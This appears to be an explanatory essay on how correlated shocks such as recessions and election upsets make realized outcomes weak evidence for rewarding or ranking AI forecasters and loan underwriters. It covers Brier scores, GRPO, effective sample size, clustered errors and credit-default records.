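# Rewarding AI judgments by realized outcomes when correlated shocks dominate the outcomes

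## What is being judged, and how outcomes become a reward

An AI system makes a *judgment* when it assigns a probability to a candidate winning an election, approves a loan or allocates money before anyone knows the result. The *realized outcome* is what then happens in the case judged, such as default or repayment. Developers can convert realized outcomes into a score, called an *outcome reward*, and use it to train the system or rank it against others.

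One event can move many outcomes at once. A recession pushes thousands of borrowers into default, and an election upset can invalidate every forecast that depended on the favourite winning. Sound judgments can then score badly and careless ones well. Adding more cases from the same period barely makes the scores more reliable, because the same event affects them all.

Lending is a clear example of the problem. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks now use AI tools to rate loan applicants and write first drafts of credit memos, and many have not revised their internal rules to match.

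### Two underwriters

Suppose a lender runs two AI underwriters, each with its own portfolio of one-year loans on the same terms. Averaged over the economic cycle, the careful underwriter's loans have a 2% probability of default and the lax underwriter's have a 4% probability. One year in five is a recession year, and nobody can tell when approving a loan whether the coming year will be one. The default rate in a recession year is six times the rate in a calm year. The lender earns 1.5% of the principal on a loan that is repaid and loses half the principal on a default.

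| | Calm year | Recession year | Average over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: default probability | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Lax: default probability | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Careful: profit on money lent | +1.0% | −1.6% | +0.5% |
| Lax: profit on money lent | +0.5% | −4.7% | −0.6% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the problem. The lax underwriter makes money four years out of five but loses money over the cycle. The careful one loses money in a recession, even though the lender ought to keep its policy. An overseer who compares the careful underwriter's record from a recession (6% defaults) with the lax one's from a calm year (2%) will probably promote the wrong system. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn more generally that scores from different sets of situations mix the forecaster's performance with how predictable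 the situations were. Their example is weather, where a score that looks superior in one season may be inferior in another.

### Three parts of one outcome

It helps to split a single outcome into pieces. Write *Y* = 1 for a default and *Y* = 0 for repayment. Let *p* be the loan's default probability given what anyone could know at approval, and let *p*ₛ be its default probability given the kind of year that actually came. Then

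*Y* = *p* + (*p*ₛ − *p*) + (*Y* − *p*ₛ).

The term *p* is the part that the underwriter's judgment controls, through the choice of borrowers. The difference *p*ₛ − *p* comes from the *shared shock*, an event that affects the outcomes of many cases at once. The remainder, *Y* − *p*ₛ, is *idiosyncratic noise*, which is chance that affects only one borrower, such as an illness or a lost contract.

When a loan from the careful book defaults in a recession, the outcome splits into 1 = 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.94, so nearly all of the bad result is noise. A similar loan that repays in the same year gives 0 = 0.02 + 0.04 − 0.06. Over 10,000 such loans, the noise terms almost cancel, and the default rate usually lands within half a percentage point of 6%. That rate still includes the four percentage points that the recession added, however many loans the lender counts.

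But the underwriter partly controls how much the shock affects the book. A recession adds four points to the careful book and eight to the lax one, because the lax underwriter picked borrowers who are more exposed to it. The 4% cycle average already includes that exposure. If an overseer excluded recession years as bad luck, the lax book would look profitable.

*Ex ante reasonableness* is how good a judgment was given the information available when the system made it. For probabilities this has an exact meaning. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training forecasting agents, defines the target as the best possible forecast given everything available by the forecast date. It distinguishes failing to find relevant information from finding it but reporting the wrong probability. An underwriter makes the first mistake if it never looks up an applicant's other debts, and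 the second if it finds them but ignores them when estimating the risk of default.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, call the target the "hidden probability" because nobody observes it. Their example is a question from December 2023 about whether SpaceX would complete an orbital flight before June 2024. The flight succeeded in March, so the training label is 100%, which no evidence available in December could have justified. They point out that one outcome lies far from the hidden probability, but the average of many similar outcomes approaches it. They imagine repeating the event many times, with everything between the forecast and the outcome drawn afresh each time. Ten thousand loans from one recession do not meet that condition, because they all share a single draw of the economy. Lee and colleagues raise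 a similar worry that a model that learns to predict economic indicators from a boom may do badly in a downturn.

### Scoring a probability

Profit can serve as the outcome reward for approvals, but probabilities need a separate score, usually a *proper scoring rule*. Under Gneiting and Raftery's definition, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

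The *Brier score* is strictly proper. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. A forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 if the loan repays and 0.9604 if it defaults. When 2% is the true probability, the expected score is

0.98 × 0.0004 + 0.02 × 0.9604 = 0.0196.

A forecast of 4% for the same loan has an expected score of 0.0200, which is worse. In general, the expected Brier score of a forecast *f* is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event, which no forecaster can reduce. The second term is the penalty for being wrong about the probability, and it is zero only when *f* = *p*.

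All of this holds in expectation. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, because even under perfect calibration about 30% of such events will not happen. A single result is therefore very little evidence of whether 0.7 was a good forecast.

### From a score to a training update

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that answers with higher rewards become more likely. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, applied the method to mathematics problems and to instructions with checkable constraints, with a reward of 10 for a verified answer and 0 otherwise.

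A popular algorithm for this is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and proceeds as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from the current model.
2. Score each answer.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score. The mean is the *baseline*, and the difference is the answer's *advantage*.
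4. Make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

As an example of these steps, a model gives four answers when asked for the default probability of one loan from the careful book. The reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better. The table leaves out the division and gives the advantages in thousandths.

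| Answer | Advantage if the loan repays | Advantage if it defaults | Average at a true probability of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.15 | −38.85 | +0.35 |
| 2% | +0.85 | −19.15 | +0.45 |
| 3% | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| 6% | −2.35 | +57.65 | −1.15 |

If a loan repays, the answer 1% has the highest advantage, and if it defaults, 6% does. The correct answer, 2%, has the highest advantage only on average, with repayment weighted at 98% and default at 2%. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the baseline doesn't change the direction of the expected update and only makes it slightly smaller.

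Researchers currently train forecasting models this way. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes rewarding a model with the negative Brier score on questions from a prediction market. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the same reward with GRPO in a live environment. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post with the forecasting developer Mantic, describes a run on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions with eight sampled answers to each.

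Outcome rewards appeal to overseers because they are cheap and hard to dispute. Lenders record defaults anyway. As Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) write in *Future-as-Label*, "Time creates free supervision". A developer can dispute a reviewer's opinion that an approval was careless much more easily than the fact that the borrower stopped paying. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits verifiable rewards with removing both the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them.

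The answer to a math problem is the same every time someone checks it, but a loan with a 2% default probability may either default or be repaid. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, distinguish between deterministic and stochastic answers in this way, and observe that most work on training models to reason has focused on deterministic ones.

### When an outcome mislabels a judgment

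An outcome reward *mislabels* two judgments when it ranks the one that was less reasonable ex ante above the other. That is, judgment *a* had a better expected score than judgment *b* given the information at the time, but *b* scored better on the actual outcome. The two judgments may be two probabilities for the same loan, or the decisions to approve and to decline it. In a calm year, approving the lax underwriter's typical applicants earns more than declining them, although declining was the better decision.

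In single cases, the worse judgment routinely gets the higher reward, but this is mostly harmless. A forecast of 0% scores better than the correct 2% on every loan that is repaid, which is 98% of them. But it scores so much worse on the rare default that the 2% forecast comes out ahead over a large number of independent loans.

A shared shock removes that protection because it shifts outcomes across the whole batch in the same direction. On the careful book, forecasts of 2% and 4% get average Brier scores of 0.0100 and 0.0108 in a calm year, so the correct forecast, 2%, wins. In a recession year the scores are 0.0580 and 0.0568, and the correct forecast loses, whether the book has 10,000 loans or 10 million. Weighted by how often each kind of year occurs, the scores average 0.0196 and 0.0200, which is the right order. The Brier score therefore ranks the forecasts correctly on average over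 all the ways the year could have gone, but an overseer sees only one of them.

A wrongly recorded outcome is a different problem. If a clerk posts a payment to the wrong account and the ledger shows a default, the label is factually wrong. Forecasting projects run into this problem when they automate record-keeping. Turtel and colleagues (2026) use a separate language model to read later news and decide whether each event happened. They accept that its errors add noise, and they discard cases it cannot settle with high confidence. Better records fix this kind of error, but even a perfect ledger would show 6% defaults in the recession.

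A badly chosen objective is a different problem, because it favours the wrong answer even on average over every possible year. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the standard example, in which a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise makes accuracy the target and is expected to produce an overconfident model. An underwriter that predicts repayment for every loan in the careful book is right 98% of the time, and this reward gives it no reason to report a 2% chance of default instead of 0%.

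GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a less obvious instance. In the table above, rewards spread about 26 times as widely when the loan defaults as when it repays, so the division cuts the relative weight of defaults by a factor of 26. The average advantage becomes 0.79 for the 1% answer and 0.59 for the correct 2% answer, so training now favours the overconfident forecast. Bereket and Leskovec found the same effect in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with a known probability. Standard GRPO drove the model to the lowest available forecast when the true probability was below one half, and to the highest when it was above. Leaving out the division restored calibration. They drew every answer independently, so no shared shock contributed to the error.

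## How correlation shrinks the evidence in many outcomes

Collecting more cases from one period averages out the noise specific to each case but not the shock they all share, so the extra cases add little evidence.

### The variance of an average

Suppose a system receives scores on *N* cases in each of *T* periods. Each score has variance *s*², any two scores from the same period have correlation *r*, and scores from different periods are independent. If the cases are loans and each score is the outcome, coded 1 for default and 0 otherwise, the average score is the default rate and *r* is the *outcome correlation*. Brier scores have the same *r* when every loan gets the same forecast, because the score then depends only on whether the loan defaults.

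The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. One period contributes *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of that period's average:

*s*²[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]/*N* = *s*²(1 − *r*)/*N* + *s*²*r*.

Averaging over *T* independent periods divides this by *T*:

Variance of the average = *s*²(1 − *r*)/(*NT*) + *s*²*r*/*T*.

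More cases per period shrink the first term. The second term does not contain *N*, so only more periods can reduce it.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average. The average of *n* independent cases has variance *s*²/*n*. Setting this equal to the one-period variance gives

*n* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

As *N* grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*. The denominator is known in survey sampling as the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to the statistician Kish.

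### What a thousand loans are worth

In the careful underwriter's book, loans default independently of each other once the kind of year is fixed. The covariance between two loans therefore comes entirely from the movement of the default probability between 1% and 6%:

0.8 × (0.01 − 0.02)² + 0.2 × (0.06 − 0.02)² = 0.0004.

The variance of a single outcome is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so *r* is 0.0004/0.0196, or about 0.02. Even a correlation this small limits the evidence to the equivalent of 49 independent loans. The table shows how precisely one year's loans estimate the 2% average default rate over the cycle. The standard error is the typical distance between the observed default rate and that average, in percentage points.

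| Loans in one year | Effective sample size | Standard error if loans were independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 1.40 | 2.43 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 0.44 | 2.05 |
| 10,000 | 49 | 0.14 | 2.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 49 | 0.01 | 2.00 |

Spreading the same 1,000 loans over ten independent years, with 100 loans a year, would raise the lender's effective sample size from 47 to 331.

The lax book has a higher correlation, about 0.04, because its borrowers are more exposed to recessions. However many loans it holds, a year of outcomes carries at most the information of 24 independent loans, so outcomes provide the least information about the underwriter that most needs checking. These figures depend on the invented default rates, but they are not extreme. With a correlation of 0.024, which is plausible given default records, 1,000 loans in one year carry the information of 40 independent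 loans.

A large loan book still gives a good estimate of the default rate for its year, but a lender deciding whether to keep an underwriter needs to know how the underwriter would do in other years.

### Presidential elections

US presidential forecasting is a harder case because a new period arrives only every four years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long a good forecaster would need to build a visibly better record than a bad one.

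They first compared a forecaster who picks the winner with a fixed probability with a pundit who flips a coin. They assumed that elections are independent of each other and that the pundit knows nothing of the forecaster's information. Both assumptions make it easier to tell the two apart. After one election, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time has a 37.5% chance of being ahead and a 50% chance of being tied. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. At 85% accuracy it takes 48 years, and at 55% it takes 2,236 years.

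Their second calculation, for probability forecasts, assumes that the favourite in every election has an 89% chance of winning and that an "oracle" always forecasts 89%. Under the Brier score, the oracle needs 28 years to be reliably ahead of someone who always says 50%, and 2,588 years to be reliably ahead of someone who always says 85%.

The same test applies to the loans. Suppose one forecaster gives every loan in the careful book the correct 2% chance of default and another gives 4%. The correct forecast has the better Brier score whenever the default rate so far is below 3%. If the loans were independent, the correct forecast would have a 95% probability of being ahead after about 700 loans. In the actual book, with unlimited loans each year, it is ahead as long as fewer than 40% of the years have been recessions. That probability is 80% after one year and 88% after ten, and it first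 passes 95% after 13 years.

### Why fifty states are not fifty elections

A presidential election also produces a result in every state, but Grimmer and colleagues use the variance formula above to show why these results add less evidence than the same number of independent results would. If polls miss one party's supporters, forecasts go wrong in many states at once. If the correlation between correct calls were 0.2, a number chosen only for illustration, 51 contests (the states and the District of Columbia) would count as fewer than five independent ones. Counties and precincts would add even less, since their errors are probably more alike.

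To test this with realistic correlations, they treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 election model as the truth and drew whole electoral maps from it. They simulated 40,000 histories of 1,000 elections each. The oracle used the model's own probabilities, while its rivals repeated their actual forecasts in every election. Polls and economic conditions stayed fixed, so only chance varied. The table shows how many elections it takes to tell the oracle from each rival at the usual 95% level.

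| Rival forecast | Scored on total electoral votes (squared error) | Scored on states (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 529 | 17 |
| The Economist | 302 | 21 |
| PredictIt | 33 | 22 |
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 29 | 14 |

State results help in this simulation. For The Economist, they cut the wait from 302 elections to 21, which is still 84 years. A forecaster can also do better on the average state but worse on the national winner, because a few large, close states decide the result.

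### Scoring margins instead of winners

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who works on The Economist's forecast, thinks the argument goes too far. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* he objects to reducing each election to a win or a loss. Forecasters also predict vote margins, and they learn more from a landslide than from a near tie. He says it would have been ridiculous to treat the 1984 or 1996 election as a coin flip, since forecasts based on the economy and incumbency predicted both correctly. In the same exchange, Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight similarly argued that a forecaster who flips coins will get safe states such as Wyoming wrong. He expected scoring vote shares to separate forecasters from guessers much sooner.

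Grimmer and colleagues answered that a sensible pundit would also know which elections were one-sided, and that showing a forecast beats such a pundit would take even longer than showing it beats a coin flip. Gelman accepts this for comparisons between serious forecasts. He thinks results can rule out very bad models, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016, but cannot rank the reasonable ones.

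Gelman is right that margins carry more information, and lenders can use the same idea by recording how much each borrower repaid instead of only whether the borrower defaulted. In the variance formula, a finer measure reduces the noise in each case but does not make the cases independent. A polling error that favours one party shifts the margins in many states together, and a recession lowers repayments across all of a lender's loans, so the number of periods still limits what an overseer can learn.

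### Error bars when cases share a period

The usual remedy in statistics is a *clustered standard error*, which allows for correlation within groups of cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for AI benchmarks in which several questions concern the same passage of text. When a shared shock is the concern, the group should be the period. The calculation runs as follows:

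1. Subtract the overall average score from the score of each case.
2. Add up these differences within each period.
3. Square each period's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide it by the total number of cases.

If the scores in a period are unrelated, their differences mostly cancel in step 2 and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. The standard error grows when the scores move together, because their differences add up. On real results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

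Analysts can also estimate uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data. They must draw whole periods, with all the cases in each. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters in this way.

Ignoring the correlation can make a significance test worthless. Suppose an auditor tests whether the careful underwriter's long-run default probability is 2%, using 10,000 loans from one year and treating them as independent. In a calm year the auditor finds a default rate near 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. In a recession the rate is near 6%, with an interval of about 5.5% to 6.5%. Both intervals exclude 2%, so the auditor rejects the true value in either case. The test should reject a true value about one year in twenty, but here it does so almost every year. A larger book makes the auditor more confident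 in the error because it narrows the interval around that year's rate.

Clustering by period cannot measure uncertainty when all the data come from one period. If an overseer clusters one year of loans by year, the differences in step 2 are measured from that year's own average, so they add up to exactly zero. The formula then returns a standard error of zero, however much default rates vary between years. Estimating that variation requires other data, such as older default records.

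A handful of periods is not much better than one. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters and warns that with 11 to 20, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Few lenders have 50 years of comparable loans. Splitting each year into quarters produces more clusters, but the quarters of one recession are hardly independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that standard confidence intervals fail in small samples even when they account for clustering, and proposes a Bayesian model of the differences between clusters. With only a few periods, that model's results would depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions about those differences.

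### What benchmarks of AI forecasters do

Many recent evaluations treat each question as independent. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, tests significance by resampling differences in Brier score between individual questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) resamples events or markets for its benchmark, Prophet Arena. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) keeps a model's five forecasts for the same question together, so repeated answers don't count as new evidence. But two questions that depend on the same election still count as separate draws.

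Some evaluations cluster more broadly. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) groups its 4,974 cases into 4,119 clusters, so that forecasts about the same event or data series at different dates stay together. This accounts for repetition within a series, but a recession would still affect many series at once. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) comes closer to clustering by period, because for questions from the benchmark ForecastBench it resamples groups that share both a source and a month. But it still treats two prediction markets as independent in the month of an election that affected both.

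The forecasting platform Metaculus once asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox by a certain date. In *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, Metaculus explained that either the virus would spread and many countries would report cases, or it would stay contained and most would not. Metaculus warned that treating such questions as independent risks overstating statistical significance.

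Correlation could matter a lot in Metaculus's tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20.03 against the professionals over 93 questions, with a 95% interval from −28.63 to −11.41. The interval assumes independent questions. By the effective-sample formula, a correlation of about 0.05 between the question scores would make this large gap statistically insignificant. The professionals also won clearly in the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and these repeated wins are more convincing than any one season's interval. By spring 2026 the gap had shrunk to −1.25, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37, but that result comes from a single season.

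Correlation can weaken a claim of equality without changing the test's verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a *p*-value of 0.41. Allowing for correlation would normally widen the error bars, so the systems would remain indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the results would also be consistent with a larger gap in either direction, which weakens the case that the two are equal.

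The human side of this comparison has especially little data. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters gave their forecasts on a single date, 21 July 2024, and that 57 of their questions from prediction markets have since been resolved. AI entries have answered up to 3,076 such questions across 33 rounds. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also criticizes the use of a single date, though the company sells superforecasters' services. Dominus estimates that the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's, with an interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. That interval comes from resampling individual questions, and a correlation below 0.01 between the questions' scores would be enough to widen it to include zero.

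More questions from the same months would do little to fix this. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster's score in one period, and therefore who tops a leaderboard, can depend on a few correct guesses about major events. They recommend testing on several separate periods, with different forecast dates as well as different resolution dates. Forecasts made in September 2024 about events in early and late 2025 all depend on the same presidential election, so the forecast dates need to be far enough apart that the election is still unknown in only one of the test periods.

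## What default records across the credit cycle show

Lenders have far more history to learn from than election forecasters do. Since 1981, the rating agency S&P Global has recorded defaults among the companies it rates. It grades each company from AAA, the safest, down to CCC and below, and calls grades of BB+ or lower speculative. S&P assigns the grade before anyone knows whether the company will default, so comparing one grade's default rate across years shows how much the credit cycle changes the outcomes of similar judgments.

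### One grade in good years and bad

The table gives yearly default rates from S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025).

| Year | BB | B | CCC and below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.91% | 11.34% | 45.45% |
| 2007 | 0.20% | 0.25% | 15.24% |
| 2009 | 0.76% | 10.87% | 49.46% |
| 2014 | 0.00% | 0.78% | 17.42% |
| 2020 | 0.94% | 3.55% | 47.88% |
| 2021 | 0.00% | 0.52% | 10.96% |
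| 2024 | 0.17% | 1.72% | 28.36% |

B-rated companies defaulted more than 40 times as often in 2009 as in 2007. Chance in individual cases cannot explain a swing of that size. S&P's counts imply that there were about 2,300 speculative-grade companies at the start of each of those years, of which 21 (0.9%) defaulted in 2007 and 223 (9.9%) in 2009. If defaults were independent and each company had about a 4% chance of defaulting every year, the yearly rate would typically differ from 4% by only 0.4 percentage points.

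The companies in a grade change from year to year, and S&P's standards may drift, so the shared shock may not explain all of the movement. But S&P would have had to relax its standards enormously to produce the change between 2007 and 2009.

Comparing default rates across different years can reverse the order of the credit grades. BB-rated companies defaulted almost 12 times as often in 2001 as B-rated companies did in 2007, even though B is the lower rating. The order is much more dependable within a single year. In every year from 1983 to 2024, B-rated companies defaulted more often than BB-rated ones, and companies rated CCC or below defaulted most often.

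Default rates also differ between recessions. The rate for grade B in 2020 was only a third of its 2009 level, even though the pandemic had closed much of the economy. Sheridan (2026), in *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings*, attributes the low number of defaults that year to extreme government support. The number of defaults also depends on what counts as one. Nearly 60% of the defaults in 2024 were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company persuades its creditors to accept less than it promised. A lender that counted only missed payments would have recorded far fewer defaults that year.

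Recent records come from fairly calm conditions. Global defaults fell by 19% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*. Sheridan reports 45 defaults by 18 June 2026, compared with 151 at the same point in 2020 and 234 in 2009. There were only seven defaults in October 2026, although S&P Global's *All Credit Research* (2026) describes growing stress among weaker companies. An AI underwriter that began lending to weaker companies in 2025 does not yet have loan outcomes from a year like 2009.

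### A one-factor model of the cycle

The two underwriters' example has only calm years and recession years, but real years vary by degree. Vasicek's one-factor model allows for this. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, built its capital formulas on the model, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) use it to examine tests of default probabilities. The model works as follows:

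1. Give each borrower a number *R*, the value of its assets at the end of the year. *R* follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Split that number into a shared part and an individual part: *R* = √*a*·*z* + √(1 − *a*)·*e*. Here *z* is the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower and positive in a good year, and *e* is the borrower's own luck. Both are standard normal and independent of each other. The *asset correlation*, *a*, is the correlation between the asset values of any two borrowers.
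3. Let the borrower default if *R* falls below Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The default probability over all possible years is then *p*.
4. Fix the state of the economy. The borrower now defaults if its own luck *e* is below (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √*a*·*z*)/√(1 − *a*), which happens with probability

*D*(*z*) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √*a*·*z*)/√(1 − *a*)).

In a large book, individual luck averages out, so *D*(*z*) is also the year's default rate.

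This example uses an asset correlation of 0.15. For the careful underwriter, *p* is 2% and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is −2.054. In a median year *z* is 0, so the default rate is Φ(−2.054/0.922), or 1.3%. In a one-in-twenty bad year *z* is −1.645, so the rate is Φ((−2.054 + 0.637)/0.922), or 6.2%. The table gives both underwriters' default rates in five kinds of year.

| Kind of year | *z* | Careful (*p* = 2%) | Lax (*p* = 4%) |
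|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten good year | +1.28 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Median year | 0 | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| One-in-ten bad year | −1.28 | 4.6% | 8.7% |
| One-in-twenty bad year | −1.64 | 6.2% | 11.4% |
| One-in-a-hundred bad year | −2.33 | 10.6% | 17.8% |

The lax underwriter's default rate in a one-in-ten good year is 0.7%, which looks better than the careful underwriter's 1.3% in a median year. The lax book's rate falls below 1.3% in about 22% of years. If an overseer compares one year of each underwriter's results, and the two years are independent, the lax underwriter looks better 29% of the time, and larger books would not lower that figure.

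The careful book's default rate averages 2%, but a few very bad years pull that average up, so the rate is below 2% in about two years out of three. A lender that judges a new underwriter by its first year of defaults will therefore usually underestimate the risk.

The model also gives the outcome correlation. Averaging *D*(*z*)² over all states of the economy gives the probability that two particular loans both default in the same year. For the careful book this is 0.00088, compared with 0.0004 if the loans were independent. The outcome correlation is the difference between these figures divided by the variance of one outcome:

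(0.00088 − 0.0004)/0.0196 ≈ 0.024.

The default correlation of 0.024 is much smaller than the asset correlation of 0.15 because default is rare. Two borrowers can both have a poor year without either falling below the threshold. Still, it caps the effective sample size at about 41 loans a year. For the lax book, the default correlation is 0.036. Using the same asset correlation, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision calculates default correlations of 0.016 for a default probability of 1% and 0.041 for 5%.

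### How well the model fits

The lax book resembles the companies that S&P rates B, whose yearly default rate averaged 3.9% from 1981 to 2024. For a 4% default probability, the model implies a rate below 1% in 15% of years and above 11% in 5% of years. B-rated companies had a rate below 1% in six of the 44 years, or 14%, and above 11% in two, or 5%. Their median rate was 3.2%, close to the model's 2.9%.

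The model somewhat overstates how widely the rates vary. In S&P's data, their standard deviation is 3.2 percentage points, which implies an outcome correlation of about 0.027 instead of 0.036. Even 0.027 is slightly too high, because some of the variation is noise from individual companies. Typical values in the Basel studies are 0.005 to 0.03, so 0.024 is plausible but near the top of the range.

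A more serious weakness is that the basic model treats each year as independent of the one before. In S&P's data, bad years come in runs, such as 1990 to 1992 and 1999 to 2002, and the speculative-grade default rate in one year has a correlation of about 0.49 with the rate in the next. If that correlation fades by the same factor with each further year, the 44 years provide only as much information about the average rate as 15 independent years would. The variance formula therefore overstates how much can be learned from a long record.

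An overseer could use published indicators to correct the default rate for the state of the economy, but the correction may be incomplete. In 2007, Das, Duffie, Kapadia and Saita found some evidence that US corporate defaults between 1979 and 2004 clustered more than their model of observable factors implied. The extra clustering could come from contagion, where one company's failure damages others, or from a common influence that nobody has measured. In either case, part of the shared shock would remain in the corrected default rate.

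### What bank supervisors concluded

Supervisors faced this problem when they began to let banks calculate capital requirements from their own estimates of default probabilities. A bank that underestimates the risk can hold less capital, so supervisors need to check the estimates. US agencies admitted in 2003 guidance, quoted in *Validation of Default Probabilities*, that there was "no generally agreed-upon statistical test" of such systems.

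The *binomial test* rejects a bank's estimated default rate if the number of defaults is too high to be plausibly due to chance. It assumes that defaults are independent. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision calculated how the rejection threshold changes when defaults are correlated. The table shows the number of defaults needed to reject an estimate of 1% at the 99% confidence level.

| Borrowers | If defaults are independent | With an asset correlation of 0.15 |
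|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 125 | 613 |

If defaults are independent, the test becomes much stricter as the number of borrowers grows. The highest acceptable default rate falls from 4% with 100 borrowers to just over 1% with 10,000. When defaults are correlated, the limit stays above 6%, because a year that bad will occasionally occur even if the 1% estimate is correct.

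A test that allows for such years misses serious errors. Suppose a bank with 10,000 borrowers reports a 1% default probability when the true probability is 2%. Under the same model, its default rate reaches the corrected threshold, and the bank fails the test, in only about 5% of years. If the true probability is 4%, the bank fails in about 20% of years.

The Basel studies reached much the same conclusion in 2005. Tests that assume defaults are independent reject sound rating systems too often, and tests that allow for correlation detect only "relatively obvious cases" of error. The studies concluded that statistical tests alone cannot validate a bank's estimates, and that supervisors should supplement them with qualitative checks. They also recommended benchmarking, which compares a bank's estimates with those from another source. The studies still recommended the binomial test as an early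 warning. A rejection would prompt a closer look at the rating system, but the bank would not lose its approval for that alone.

The Basel rules also limit how much one year can influence an estimate. A bank that uses its own models must base each grade's default probability on a long-run average of yearly default rates. At least one source of data must cover five years, and the data must include a representative mix of good and bad years. This prevents a bank from treating the results of a boom as normal. But if rates are as persistent as in S&P's data, five consecutive years carry only about as much information as 2.3 independent ones. According to the 2005 studies, tests would remain weak with five years of data.

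A long-run average default rate can also differ from next year's default probability. Some banks grade borrowers by how they would fare over the whole cycle. According to the Basel studies, the probability of default in the coming year for such a grade is below the long-run average when the economy is at its peak and above it in a trough. The average is therefore the right standard for a lending policy that will run for many years, but the wrong one for an underwriter that reports next year's default probability and has good evidence about where the economy is heading.

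Supervisors are still working on better tests. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, proposes a binomial test that corrects for correlation between years as well as between borrowers. It applies the test to banks' models using data from 2017 to 2024, and looks for persistent errors instead of relying on one bad result.

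### Loose lending or falling house prices

Research on the US subprime mortgage crisis has tried to separate the effects of a shock from those of bad judgment. Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. Palmer (2015), in *Why Did So Many Subprime Borrowers Default During the Crisis*, reports that subprime loans made in 2006 and 2007 were about three times as likely to default within three years as those made in 2003 and 2004. Palmer attributes the increase in large part to falling house prices, though many people blamed looser lending standards. The fall in prices left more of the later borrowers owing more than their homes were worth, so they could not escape an unaffordable loan by selling the house and repaying the lender in full.

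Lending did get worse, however. In *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011) found that loan quality declined for six consecutive years before the crisis, after adjusting the performance of individual loans for borrower and loan characteristics and economic conditions. The companies that packaged the mortgages into securities were partly aware of the decline, but rapidly rising house prices between 2003 and 2005 hid it from anyone who looked only at defaults.

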